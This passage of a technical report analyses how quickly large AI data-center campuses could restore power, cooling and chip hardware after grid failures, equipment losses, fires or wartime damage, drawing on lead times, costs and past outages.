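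Lawrence estimates that full backup for the largest campuses, those above 100 megawatts, often costs tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, backup for a gigawatt campus would probably cost several hundred million, or 1 to 2 percent of the price of the campus. This can still be a bad investment for a training site on a reliable grid. If backup costs $500 million and lasts 15 years, it costs about $33 million a year before maintenance. The nine hours of outages a year that 99.9 percent availability allows would waste about $7.5 million of the campus's fixed costs, plus some lost training work.

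A month-long outage would waste about $600 million. On the same assumptions, full backup would pay for itself if the owner expected such an outage about once every 18 years and could get the fuel. Companies that plan for ordinary grid faults can therefore reasonably choose a design that leaves them exposed in a war.

Microsoft's 2025 design omits generators and UPS for the AI chips but includes on-site energy storage to smooth the power swings that large training jobs cause. An operator who skips backup for the chips may still want it for the data storage, the network, the controls and enough pumps to cool the halls safely. If those came to 15 percent of a gigawatt, 48 engines could power those loads. The campus would stop training but keep its checkpoints available, and it could restart soon after power returned.

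Lawrence doubts that most builders will accept less than full backup, because most sites need to support a mix of work and customers still demand guarantees. Lawrence cites a cryptocurrency-mining company that lost more than $60 million of production in early 2024 after long outages at sites without redundant power. Lawrence's employer, the Uptime Institute, certifies data centers for reliability, so it has an interest in the question, but it also knows of very large AI sites that have kept full backup.

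Large batteries could replace part of the conventional equipment. E Source's *What technologies are competing to solve the power challenges* describes a proposal for site-wide batteries that respond in 30 milliseconds. A UPS responds in about 10 milliseconds, so the site would still need one, but it could be much smaller. Batteries are less suited to long outages. Supplying a gigawatt for a day takes 24,000 megawatt-hours, or 4,800 shipping-container batteries of 5 megawatt-hours each, which would then need recharging. Batteries can also catch fire, as a UPS battery did at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, in 2025.

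### Campuses that generate their own power

Some developers use on-site generation as their main supply because a grid connection would take too long. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that American utilities and grid operators have received requests for roughly 1,000 gigawatts of new load. E Source cites a count of 46 data centers, totaling 56 gigawatts, that plan to build their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) gives a narrower count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, where on-site power is the primary supply. Some of the difference probably comes from sites that intend to switch to the grid later.

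Most of these plants burn natural gas. A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. Large turbines produce hundreds of megawatts each. Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, produce tens of megawatts and start faster. A gas engine drives its generator with pistons, like a truck engine, and usually produces between 1 and 20 megawatts, so a campus needs dozens or hundreds of them. *From Backup to Prime Time* (Ross, 2026) describes a Utah developer that has chosen such a fleet.

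Fuel cells generate electricity by reacting fuel with oxygen without burning it. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), one type can reach full output within seconds and could replace tens of megawatts of diesel backup. As a main supply, fuel cells are better at steady output and need batteries or flexible computing to handle fast changes in demand. Turbines and engines follow a changing load better.

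On-site power plants struggle with AI training because hundreds of thousands of chips start and stop computing together, so a campus's demand can jump or fall by a large fraction within seconds. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports broken cranks in gas engines and cracks in turbines. Operators install batteries to absorb the swings, but some batteries have worn out within months or even weeks. One person who finances data centers told Malik that some facilities achieve closer to 80 percent uptime than the near-continuous operation their investors expected. The uptime figure is a single anonymous estimate, but several sources describe the mechanical failures. The developer of a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus has delayed its first power from 2027 to 2028 to engineer for 99.999 percent reliability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a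 year.

### Dependence on gas and on a shared plant

A campus with its own gas-fired plant can run through a blackout or the loss of its grid transformers, but it still needs gas. If the plant turns 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, producing 1,000 megawatts takes 2,500 megawatts of gas, or about 6 million cubic meters a day. Storing even a few days' supply would require a large liquefied-gas facility, so almost every such campus relies on a pipeline. Some turbines can switch to diesel, but the campus then depends on tanker deliveries again.

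Pipelines can also fail to get built. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected one that was to supply fuel cells at a planned 2.5-gigawatt campus. Axios says the rejection could contribute to a delay of years. A week later, a much smaller off-grid data center lost the use of its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel. Its owner had bought a backup for the power plant, which off-grid sites need more than grid-connected ones.

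Smaller units make spare capacity cheaper. To produce 1,000 megawatts with one spare unit (N+1), a campus could install three 500-megawatt turbines, which provide 50 percent more capacity than it needs, or twenty-one 50-megawatt turbines, which provide 5 percent more. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* mentions that some AI sites want two spares, which would raise the extra capacity to 10 percent with the smaller turbines. Lawrence expects spare units at a working power plant to cost relatively less than a separate backup fleet, partly because the owner can sell some of the surplus power to the grid.

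Spare turbines don't help if the gas line, the plant's control system or its outgoing switchgear fails, because all the turbines depend on them. A campus with both a grid connection and its own plant is much more resilient, provided that the two supplies stay separate until they are close to the halls.

### Lead times, rentals and second-hand machines

The table's figures for small diesel generators come from a dealer's guide, Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026*, and those for large ones come from Data Center Frontier's *Generac Sharpens Focus on Data Center Power*. The figure for jet-derived turbines comes from an order described in EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). For large turbines, the low end comes from Penrod's *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026), and the high end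 comes from Wood Mackenzie, which EconoTimes cites.

| Equipment | Wait for a new unit | Other ways to get one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diesel generators up to 600 kW | 12 to 30 weeks | Easy to rent and to move by truck |
| Data-center diesel generators, often 2 to 4 MW | 50 to 90 weeks | Owners can move them between sites, and rental units are usually smaller |
| Jet-derived turbines, about 50 MW | About 15 months | Trailer-mounted versions, active used market |
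| Large gas turbines | 3 to 6 years | Used market, but moving one is a major project |
| Large batteries | Probably several months to a year | Containers that trucks can move |

The battery estimate is rough. Factories make battery containers in volume, so the transformers and switchgear that connect them may well take longer to arrive than the containers themselves. China makes most of the world's battery cells, so a war that cut off that supply would lengthen the wait.

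Some buyers wait longer for large diesel generators than the table suggests. *Buried in Stargate's Permits* (Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues) found waits of up to 107 weeks at the biggest makers. That figure deserves some caution because the publisher's investment arm was betting on the share price of Generac, a rival that promises faster delivery.

For large turbines, most of the recent figures are toward the long end. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives a wait of five years. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031, and Robb (2026), in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, puts delivery of new orders in 2032. Robb also reports that some developers are buying ordinary industrial boilers and steam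 turbines because they can get them sooner. Wood Mackenzie attributes the turbine shortage partly to the blades, which manufacturers grow as single metal crystals to withstand the heat. It expects orders to peak in 2026, while Siemens Energy's executives think demand could stay high until 2035, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026).

Jet-derived turbines could help a damaged campus recover. In April 2026 the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered thirteen 50-megawatt units, with delivery planned by summer 2027. The manufacturer, ProEnergy, uses overhauled aircraft-engine cores, which avoids much of the queue for new parts. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* reports that ProEnergy had delivered more than a gigawatt of these turbines to two data-center customers by 2025. Those turbines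 sit on trailers, so a company with several campuses could in principle move some to a damaged one.

Wood Mackenzie projects that turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, while Utility Dive's *5-year waits and rising costs* gives a figure of about $3,000, which probably covers a whole power plant. Wood Mackenzie estimates that turbines account for 20 to 30 percent of the cost of a plant that also captures their exhaust heat, so at $600 per kilowatt for turbines, the whole plant would cost $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt.

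Used turbines in good condition sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. One recent pair of 14.5-megawatt units sold for about $430,000 per megawatt. Even at the higher price, a gigawatt of used turbines would cost no more than an idle campus loses in about 12 weeks. An owner facing a two-year wait for transformers would therefore want to buy every suitable turbine on the market, though nobody seems to know how many there are.

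### Months without a transformer

A 72-hour diesel supply would cover about one three-hundredth of a 128-week wait for a replacement transformer. After that, even a fully backed-up campus would depend on fuel deliveries. Makers rate most standby engines for a few hundred hours of use a year, but a month of continuous running is 720 hours, so engines would soon need overhauls and some would fail. American limits on running hours may be less of an obstacle. According to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*, federal law sets no limit in an emergency such as a grid failure, though it caps other uses at 100 hours. Regulators would have to decide how long an outage caused by a missing transformer counts as an emergency.

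Generators cannot power a hall that has lost its own distribution equipment, because grid power and generator power usually reach the hall through some of the same switchgear, cables and UPS units. If a fire destroys those, the chips stay off even if the generators still work. Crews can lay temporary cables around a damaged panel, but the currents at 480 volts are so large that each panel needs a thick bundle of them. New switchgear usually takes longer to arrive than a small generator.

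The best reply to these objections is that the owner can replace a gigawatt in stages. Suppose a campus has lost all its large transformers and has no backup for its chips, but its halls, distribution equipment and gas line are intact. After two months it has rented 100 megawatts of diesel generators. After 15 months it has added thirteen 50-megawatt turbines, which bring the total to 750 megawatts, and after 30 months the new transformers arrive. Over the 30 months the campus would deliver about 42 percent of its normal computing, compared with none without the generators and turbines. A partial supply from a neighboring substation would raise that share.

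This schedule is plausible for one damaged campus in a country whose industry still works. If a war damaged several campuses, their owners would compete for the same few machines with each other and with utilities trying to restore power to cities. The schedule also depends on a gas line large enough for a power plant, which a campus designed to run entirely on grid power may not have. Without one, the owner could run only as much of the campus as trucked diesel could power. At 22 tankers a day for each 100 megawatts, that might be a fifth of the campus or less.

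## Chillers, cooling towers and coolant loops

Generators can restore a campus's power, but the chips also need working cooling. Dense AI racks overheat within seconds if their coolant stops flowing. Cooling is usually quicker to restore than high-voltage power because cooling systems consist mostly of medium-sized machines that factories deliver in less than a year. The main exceptions are parts that a whole block of the campus shares, such as a pipe, a control system or a water supply.

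### Moving 100 megawatts of heat

Heat passes from the cold plate on each chip to a coolant distribution unit, then to the building's water loop and finally to the outside air. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates that cold plates usually cover the parts that produce 70 to 80 percent of a server's heat, while in a newer example from Ko and colleagues, 95 percent of the heat goes into the liquid. Fans and air handlers remove the rest, which would be 5 to 30 megawatts in a hypothetical 100-megawatt block. If they fail, the servers in a liquid-cooled hall have to slow down or stop.

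The amount of water the block has to pump follows from

Q = ṁ · c · ΔT

where Q is the heat removed per second, ṁ the mass of water flowing per second, c the heat that warms a kilogram of water by 1 °C (4,186 joules), and ΔT the rise in the water's temperature. For 100 megawatts and a rise of 10 °C,

ṁ = 100,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kg/s

That is 2.4 tonnes a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. A chart in Vertiv's *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature* assumes 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, which gives 2.5 tonnes a second.

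Pumping this much water takes only about 1 megawatt per loop, or 1 percent of the heat the loop carries, assuming 75 percent efficient pumps and a pressure drop of 3 bar through the pipes and heat exchangers.

Chillers need much more electricity. A chiller evaporates a refrigerant, which absorbs heat from the building's water. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hot enough to release that heat outdoors and turn back into liquid. If a chiller moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity, cooling the 100-megawatt block takes 20 megawatts, and the outdoor equipment must release 120 megawatts of heat instead of 100. In cool weather, many sites can bypass the chillers and use a heat exchanger, which has no compressor.

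Trane's *Data Center Line Card* (2026), a manufacturer's catalog, lists a coolant distribution unit that handles up to 1.35 megawatts, so the block would need about 75 of them. Trane's largest air-cooled chillers handle about 3 megawatts each, so the block would need about 34 if all its heat had to go through chillers. Some makers are moving to bigger units. Megaproject's *Johnson Controls highlights data center cooling innovations at AHR 2026* (2026) mentions a forthcoming 10-megawatt chiller, and ten of those would replace the 34.

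### Evaporative, closed-loop and outside-air designs

A cooling tower sprays warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, which can cool the rest below the air temperature. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes of water, so it cannot cool the water below the air temperature. On a 35 °C day with 40 percent humidity, a tower could supply water at roughly 28 °C and a dry cooler at about 43 °C.

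Whether that difference matters depends on the coolant temperature the chips need. Ko and colleagues' warm-water design could use the dry cooler's 43 °C water directly. But in the chart that Vertiv describes, the coolant temperature required by successive chips levels off at 30 °C. A site that follows that chart needs chillers in summer if it has dry coolers, but might barely manage without them if it has towers.

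The advantage of dry coolers is that they use almost no water. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules, so a block that got rid of all its heat by evaporation would use

100,000,000 / 2,450,000 × 86,400 ≈ 3,500,000 kg a day

or about 3,500 cubic meters (930,000 gallons). In practice some of the heat warms the air instead, which lowers the figure. But operators also have to drain part of the water before minerals build up in it. If they drain one liter for every three that evaporate, the total comes to about 4,700 cubic meters. A gigawatt campus would need ten times as much, consistent with Livio and colleagues' statement that large sites can use millions of gallons a day.

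Some data centers, including ones built by the Russian internet company Yandex, skip the water loop and blow filtered outside air through the halls. This works well for ordinary servers in a cool climate, but air holds very little heat. Removing 100 megawatts with a 10 °C temperature rise would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air a second, roughly 3,500 times the volume of water needed. A dense AI hall could use outside air only for the small share of heat that its liquid cooling does not carry. Outside air can also bring in smoke, whose soot damages electronics.

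| Design | Water use for 100 MW | Main limit | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaporative (cooling towers) | About 3,500 m³ a day, plus drainage | Humid weather | A steady water supply, and frost protection in winter |
| Closed-loop (dry coolers) | Almost none | Hot weather, unless it has chillers | Many fans, a large outdoor area, and extra power for any chillers |
| Outside air | Little or none | Too weak for dense racks | Clean, cool air |

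Where water is scarce, the industry is moving away from cooling towers. The Farnsworth Group's *Data Center Cooling* reports that towers are no longer the default because cities and states are tightening their water rules. This makes new campuses less dependent on the local water utility and more dependent on electricity.

### Why liquid-cooled racks have less time

If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the cold water already in the system can absorb heat for a while. The time it buys is

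t = m · c · ΔT / P

where m is the mass of water, ΔT the temperature rise the chips can tolerate, and P the heat going in. A store of 1,000 cubic meters with a 10 °C margin gives

t = 1,000,000 × 4,186 × 10 / 100,000,000 ≈ 420 seconds

or about seven minutes. That is often enough for generators to start and chillers to come back on, which is how the consulting engineers at Cundall describe the sequence in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*. Designers can add a small storage tank or use larger pipes to get the extra volume, according to the mechanical engineers' society ASME. But to last a day, the block would need about 206,000 cubic meters, or more than 80 Olympic pools, so stored water is no answer to a long outage.

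If the pumps also stop, the stored water can't reach the chips. By the same formula, 50 grams of water in a cold plate above a one-kilowatt chip would warm by 10 °C in about two seconds.

Air-cooled servers warm more slowly without cooling because they produce much less heat for their weight. An ordinary server might weigh 20 kilograms and draw 500 watts, and would take about 28 seconds to warm by 1 °C without cooling. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a server with eight AI chips as having a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree, including its water, slightly less than the ordinary server's. At an assumed 10 kilowatts, it warms by 1 °C every 1.2 seconds, and very little heat escapes through the case. In the air-cooled hall, battery-powered fans also keep moving the room's air, which transfers some of its heat to the racks, floor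 and walls.

Estimates of the margin vary, mostly because chips differ. *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a request for research by ASHRAE, the American society of cooling engineers, cites time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. It also cites tests of liquid-cooled servers in which processors slowed down about 30 seconds after the flow stopped, but those servers had a design power of at most 160 watts, far less than today's AI chips. Davis and Bizo give "seconds" for most cold plates, 30 to 60 seconds for cold plates in which the coolant boils, and minutes for servers in tanks of liquid. *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, by Vertiv, which sells backup power for cooling, says a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. That is probably the extreme case, but a margin of seconds is well supported.

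Operators typically don't connect cooling to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). An air-cooled hall can tolerate this because it can run for at least a minute without cooling, but ASHRAE expects existing backup systems to fail to protect liquid-cooled equipment in many cases. Pumps need only about 1 percent as much power as the chips, so adding batteries for them is a cheap improvement. Batteries for the chillers would have to supply about twenty times as much power as those for the pumps, and stored chilled water can provide most of the same protection.

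### How chips protect themselves

When a chip's temperature sensors read too high, the chip throttles, which means it slows its clock and lowers its voltage. Throttling begins at about 85 °C on the Nvidia V100, an older AI chip, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026), while recent AI chips in air-cooled halls normally run at 50 to 72 °C. In the same paper, changing the chip's clock speed took about 50 milliseconds, fast enough to help even in a liquid-cooled rack. If the temperature keeps rising, the server shuts off its own power.

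A cooling failure therefore usually leaves a campus with chips that are off but intact. However, Davis and Bizo list chip damage as a possible result of a pump failure, and Vertiv warns that memory, power regulators and storage may lack equivalent protection. A leak inside a server is worse than lost flow because the water can short-circuit the electronics, and the server then typically has to be replaced.

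Throttling in a few hot racks can also slow an entire large training job, because its chips wait for one another at each step. The slowdown can last until software removes the hot racks from the job.

### Many units, shared parts

If one of 34 parallel chillers fails, the block loses about 3 percent of its cooling, or none if it has a spare or two. Losing one coolant distribution unit also has a limited effect, but each unit serves particular racks, and those racks lose cooling unless a neighboring unit can take over.

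Redundant chillers may all depend on the same pipes, pumps, controls, power feed and water. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* warns that they give limited protection against a fault in any of these. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) described how a fault in one UPS stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps that served its data center. Staff had to shut down computers as the room overheated. When they presented the incident, they did not yet know why all three sets had stopped.

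Shared causes were also behind longer outages at commercial sites:

| Outage | What failed | Duration and effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba Cloud, Hong Kong, December 2022 | Four main chillers, after a blockage in the water circuit | Full cooling after 10 hours, last servers after 14 |
| CyrusOne, Illinois, November 2025 | Overloaded cooling system, then several chillers | Markets run by CME Group closed for more than 10 hours |
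| Amazon Web Services, Virginia, May 2026 | Several chillers in one hall at the same time | Normal cooling after 21.5 hours |

Alibaba's Hong Kong site had four backup chillers for its four main ones (2N). *Inside Alibaba Cloud Hong Kong Region C Outage* (Programmer DD) summarizes the company's explanation that the backups could not start independently. Crews spent more than three hours refilling the system with water by hand and another three or more changing the controls that tied the chillers together. Meanwhile, the heat set off fire sprinklers in one room, which flooded power cabinets and damaged hardware. Some customers lost service for more than 24 hours (Qu, 2022, *Alibaba cloud services unit’s review finds system breakdown a week ago*).

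The outage in Illinois began when workers did not follow the procedure for draining cooling towers before a freeze. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that the site never lost power. CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually led to the chiller failures. It had a backup site but did not switch to it because it had been told to expect a short outage. An operator who doesn't know how long a repair will take can easily lose more time by not switching to a backup than the repair requires.

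Amazon's servers shut themselves down when they got too hot. The company's status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), show that some racks had power again within five hours, but engineers restored the cooling in stages, which repeatedly took longer than they expected. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, one of the affected customers, was disrupted for about eight hours and needed another twelve to recover fully, according to its *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026). Part of that delay came from software, including a trading system that ran in a single building and could not move to another automatically.

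All these sites recovered within about a day because their cooling machines were mostly repairable or only needed restarting. The outages are good evidence that a shared fault can defeat redundancy and that intact chips can run again soon after cooling is restored. They provide little evidence about how long recovery would take if the chillers were wrecked.

### Replacing the equipment

If the machines are beyond repair, the owner has to wait for new ones. Most of the figures below come from *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight. The figure for coolant distribution units comes from Fierce Network's *AI boom heats up demand for data center cooling tech*. The figure for pumps is a rough estimate, based on how many factories make them for other industries.

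| Equipment | Lead time |
| --- | --- |
| Chillers and cooling towers | 20 to 43 weeks worldwide (2026) |
| Air handlers for chip halls | About 24 weeks in North America (2025–26) |
| Factory-assembled cooling modules | About 38 weeks in North America (2025–26), up from 32 in 2024 |
| Coolant distribution units | Up to a year from some makers (2025) |
| Large pumps | Probably a few weeks to several months |

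The entry for the coolant distribution unit has the weakest support. It comes from the head of one manufacturer, LiquidStack, who was describing competitors' delays and said demand was four to five times supply. Manufacturers have had time to expand since then, so the current wait may well be shorter.

Linesight puts lead times for large generators at 100 to 105 weeks in the Americas, and Wood Mackenzie's average for power transformers was 128 weeks. Cooling equipment has also risen less in price, by about 10 to 12 percent from early 2024 to late 2026 for most types in North America. Linesight sees signs that supply is stabilizing, but data-center operators are less optimistic. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Spending and Supply Chain Survey* (2026), 30 percent expected cooling to be among the equipment worst affected by supply problems over the next two to three years, more than chose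 servers or switchgear.

An owner may not have to wait for a factory to build a chiller. In May 2026, CFM Distributors' *Factory Lead Times* (2026) noted that some air-cooled chillers in stock could be available in days. Those are probably smaller than the units a campus would normally buy, but chillers of different sizes can usually share a water loop if engineers adjust the flow.

Installation might add days or a few weeks for one building. A crew has to isolate the damaged section with valves, replace the pipe, test it under pressure and flush out debris that could clog the very narrow channels in the cold plates. It then fills the loop with treated water, lets out trapped air and restarts the racks in batches. Repairing many buildings at once would take longer, since they would all need the same pipefitters and refrigeration technicians.

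### Rented chillers and reduced load

Manufacturers and specialist firms rent out chillers, usually on trailers or skids. Trane (2026) offers them to data centers to supplement permanent equipment. If a large rental unit provides 1.5 megawatts of cooling, the 100-megawatt block would need 67 units and roughly 25 megawatts of electricity to run them. Even at $50,000 a month each, they would cost about $3.4 million a month, less than the block loses in two idle days.

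Availability is a bigger obstacle than price. A gigawatt campus would need about 670 machines, and it is unclear whether any country's rental companies could supply that many, particularly in summer, when hospitals and factories also want them. Renting is realistic for a single building. CyrusOne brought in extra equipment during its outage, and Dey reported for Reuters two days later that the company had already installed additional backup cooling.

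Running the chips more slowly can stretch whatever cooling is left. A processor's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If both fall by 20 percent, power falls by almost half:

0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51

In theory, a block with half its cooling could therefore run all its chips at about 80 percent speed, which is much better than running half of them at full speed. Real chips save less power when slowed, because some of their power use does not depend on clock speed and their voltage cannot drop below a minimum. Memory and network equipment also keep drawing power. The block might keep 60 to 70 percent of its normal computing, so it would still lose a smaller share of its computing than of its cooling.

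The effect of losing chillers also depends on the weather. A block that loses them in November may be able to run until spring on heat exchangers and towers alone, if its pipes include a bypass. If it loses them in July, it might have to slow down every afternoon and speed up again at night.

### Compared with high-voltage power

Cooling is generally easier to restore than transformer capacity because a campus can replace chillers one at a time, with each restoring 3 megawatts of cooling. The hypothetical campus's four large transformers each carry up to 300 megawatts, and the owner may wait more than two years for a replacement. Chillers are also less specific to their site, so an owner with several campuses could move some between them.

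Water supply is an exception for sites with cooling towers. For each 100 megawatts, replacing 3,500 cubic meters of water a day by road would take about 118 tankers, compared with 22 for diesel. Wells or a temporary pipeline would be more practical where possible. Otherwise the owner would have to add dry coolers, with the usual wait for new equipment.

Cooling can also be harder to restore inside the chip halls. An operator may be able to bring in electricity from a neighboring substation, but heat has to leave each rack through pipes that fit it. Davis and Bizo found that server vendors may be reluctant to approve their hardware for another company's cooling system, so a spare coolant distribution unit might be unsuitable even if it has enough capacity. A gigawatt campus would need about 750 of these units. If some makers still take a year to deliver, replacing a large share of them could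 easily take longer than replacing the chillers outside.

Chillers and pumps also need switchgear, which can take longer to arrive than the chillers and pumps themselves. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives lead times of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America. If a fire destroyed both the chillers and the switchgear that feeds them, the new chillers could arrive months before the owner could power them, unless it had spare switchgear or could rent generators to run them separately.

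## Chip halls and the network that joins them

The chip halls hold most of a campus's value. Replacing the equipment in a 100-megawatt hall would cost roughly $4 billion to $5 billion at late-2026 prices, and the owner would have to get it ahead of buyers who ordered earlier. But crews can often clean up smoke and water damage, and a training run can continue on other chips if a saved copy survives.

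### What a hall contains

A hall consists mostly of racks. Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. According to Nvidia, it also holds 36 general-purpose processors, network cards and the switches that link the accelerators. The chips sit in shallow servers called trays, which slide out for repair.

Each accelerator shares a package with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data far faster than ordinary memory could. Technicians cannot replace a faulty stack on its own, so a memory fault usually means replacing the accelerator too.

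Power shelves in or beside the rack convert the hall's supply to the low-voltage direct current that the trays use. A manifold, a pair of vertical pipes, carries coolant to every tray and back. Its couplings seal themselves when a technician disconnects them. Copper cables link the chips within a rack, but copper cannot carry such high-speed signals more than a few meters. Links between racks therefore use optical transceivers, small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light for the fiber and back.

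### What it costs to refill a hall

Racks have become much more expensive, partly because of a memory shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* gives an estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. The accelerators, at $50,000 each, account for $3.6 million of that, and memory and flash storage for about $2 million. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein, an investment bank, expects $9.1 million.

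The table applies these prices to a hall with 100 megawatts of computing power, assuming that a Vera Rubin rack draws about 200 kilowatts. If a rack actually draws 10 percent more, the hall would hold 9 percent fewer racks and cost 9 percent less.

| | Previous generation | Vera Rubin, lower price | Vera Rubin, higher price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power per rack | 142 kW | 200 kW | 200 kW |
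| Racks | 704 | 500 | 500 |
| Accelerators | 50,700 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Price per rack | $4 million | $7.8 million | $9.1 million |
| Cost of all racks | $2.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $4.6 billion |

Switches, cables and storage outside the racks might add $200 million, based on an earlier Bernstein breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which puts switches at about 3 percent of a site's total cost and storage at 1 to 1.5 percent.

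For comparison, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center a little over $500 million. Losing a hall's contents would therefore cost its owner several times as much as leaving the hall idle for a year.

An owner who lost older racks might not need to replace all of them. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin can train AI models with a quarter as many accelerators as the previous generation. If so, about 176 new racks could do the work of the 704 old ones, for $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion. Nvidia presumably chose a favorable example, but even a factor of two would halve the number of racks needed.

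### Why replacements are scarce

In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in data-center revenue, or about $1.2 billion a day. The racks for the hypothetical hall would equal about four days of these sales, and those for a gigawatt campus about a month. Factories could therefore replace even a whole campus's racks fairly quickly if other buyers gave up their places in line. But demand is so strong that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

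Advanced packaging, which mounts an accelerator's processor and memory side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, is one of the main bottlenecks in accelerator supply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. The supply of accelerators was therefore limited by packaging and memory rather than by processor production.

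By 2026, the processors were scarce too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm, were in short supply, as was its packaging. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis) projects that AI chips will take 86 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2027, and describes the company as the "kingmaker" among its customers. HBM needs about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and computers.

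A government could probably find the chips for one hall if it made that a priority. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the smartphone industry's share of the older process could produce 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The hall's 36,000 accelerators would take just over 1 percent of the smartphone share. They would also need packaging and memory, which are harder to divert because AI chips already use most of both.

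The research firm TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly in 2027, when TSMC's CoWoS capacity should grow by more than 60 percent, according to SemiMedia. However, packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, so a factory could not expand much in response to an attack.

Making an advanced chip from a blank wafer takes several months, so a new order would probably take at least half a year, even with top priority. An owner with several campuses could avoid most of that wait by diverting finished racks from a site still under construction.

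All this assumes that the owner can buy from Nvidia and that TSMC's factories are working. American export controls restrict sales to some countries, and Nvidia's latest forecast includes no data-center computing revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). A Chinese owner would have to rely largely on domestic or smuggled chips. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply to almost everyone.

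### Fire, soot and water

Intense heat permanently ruins servers by charring boards, melting solder and deforming connectors. Smoke reaches many more servers than flames do, because fans spread it around the hall and pull it through the equipment. Soot is largely carbon, which conducts electricity. Particles that settle between the closely spaced contacts on a server board can cause short circuits, as specialists explain in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). They believe that halls cooled with outside air are especially exposed and that liquid cooling offers better protection. A liquid-cooled hall still circulates some air, so smoke from a fire inside the building can still reach its servers.

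Smoke also causes corrosion. PVC, a common cable insulation, releases hydrogen chloride when it burns, and burning lithium-ion batteries release hydrogen fluoride. Both gases combine with moisture to form acids that attack copper, silver and solder. The corrosion continues after the fire is out, so a server can pass a test the next day and fail a month later. Restoration crews therefore dry the air as soon as they can, often before they start cleaning.

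Water mainly damages equipment that is powered on. It short-circuits live boards and can dissolve their copper tracks. A board that was off when it got wet often survives if a crew rinses and dries it soon. Sprinkler water leaves minerals and carries soot into places that smoke alone would not reach. Coolant from a broken pipe often contains glycol and leaves a film that crews have to wash off.

The table gives typical outcomes for equipment that smoke or water reached but flames did not.

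| Equipment | Usual outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Server boards and accelerators | Often cleanable if they were off while dirty or wet |
| Power supplies and fans | Usually cheaper to replace |
| Fiber connectors | Cleanable |
| Optical transceivers | Usually replaced if smoke or water got inside |
| Cold plates and manifolds | Reusable after flushing and a pressure test, if the seals survived |
| Storage drives | Specialists can often recover the data, even if the drive is not fit for further use |

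Crews vacuum off loose soot, wash the boards with purified water or a solvent, and dry them at a low temperature. Technicians then have to prove that each server is fit for use by running its chips at full load, testing its memory and links, and comparing its output with known results.

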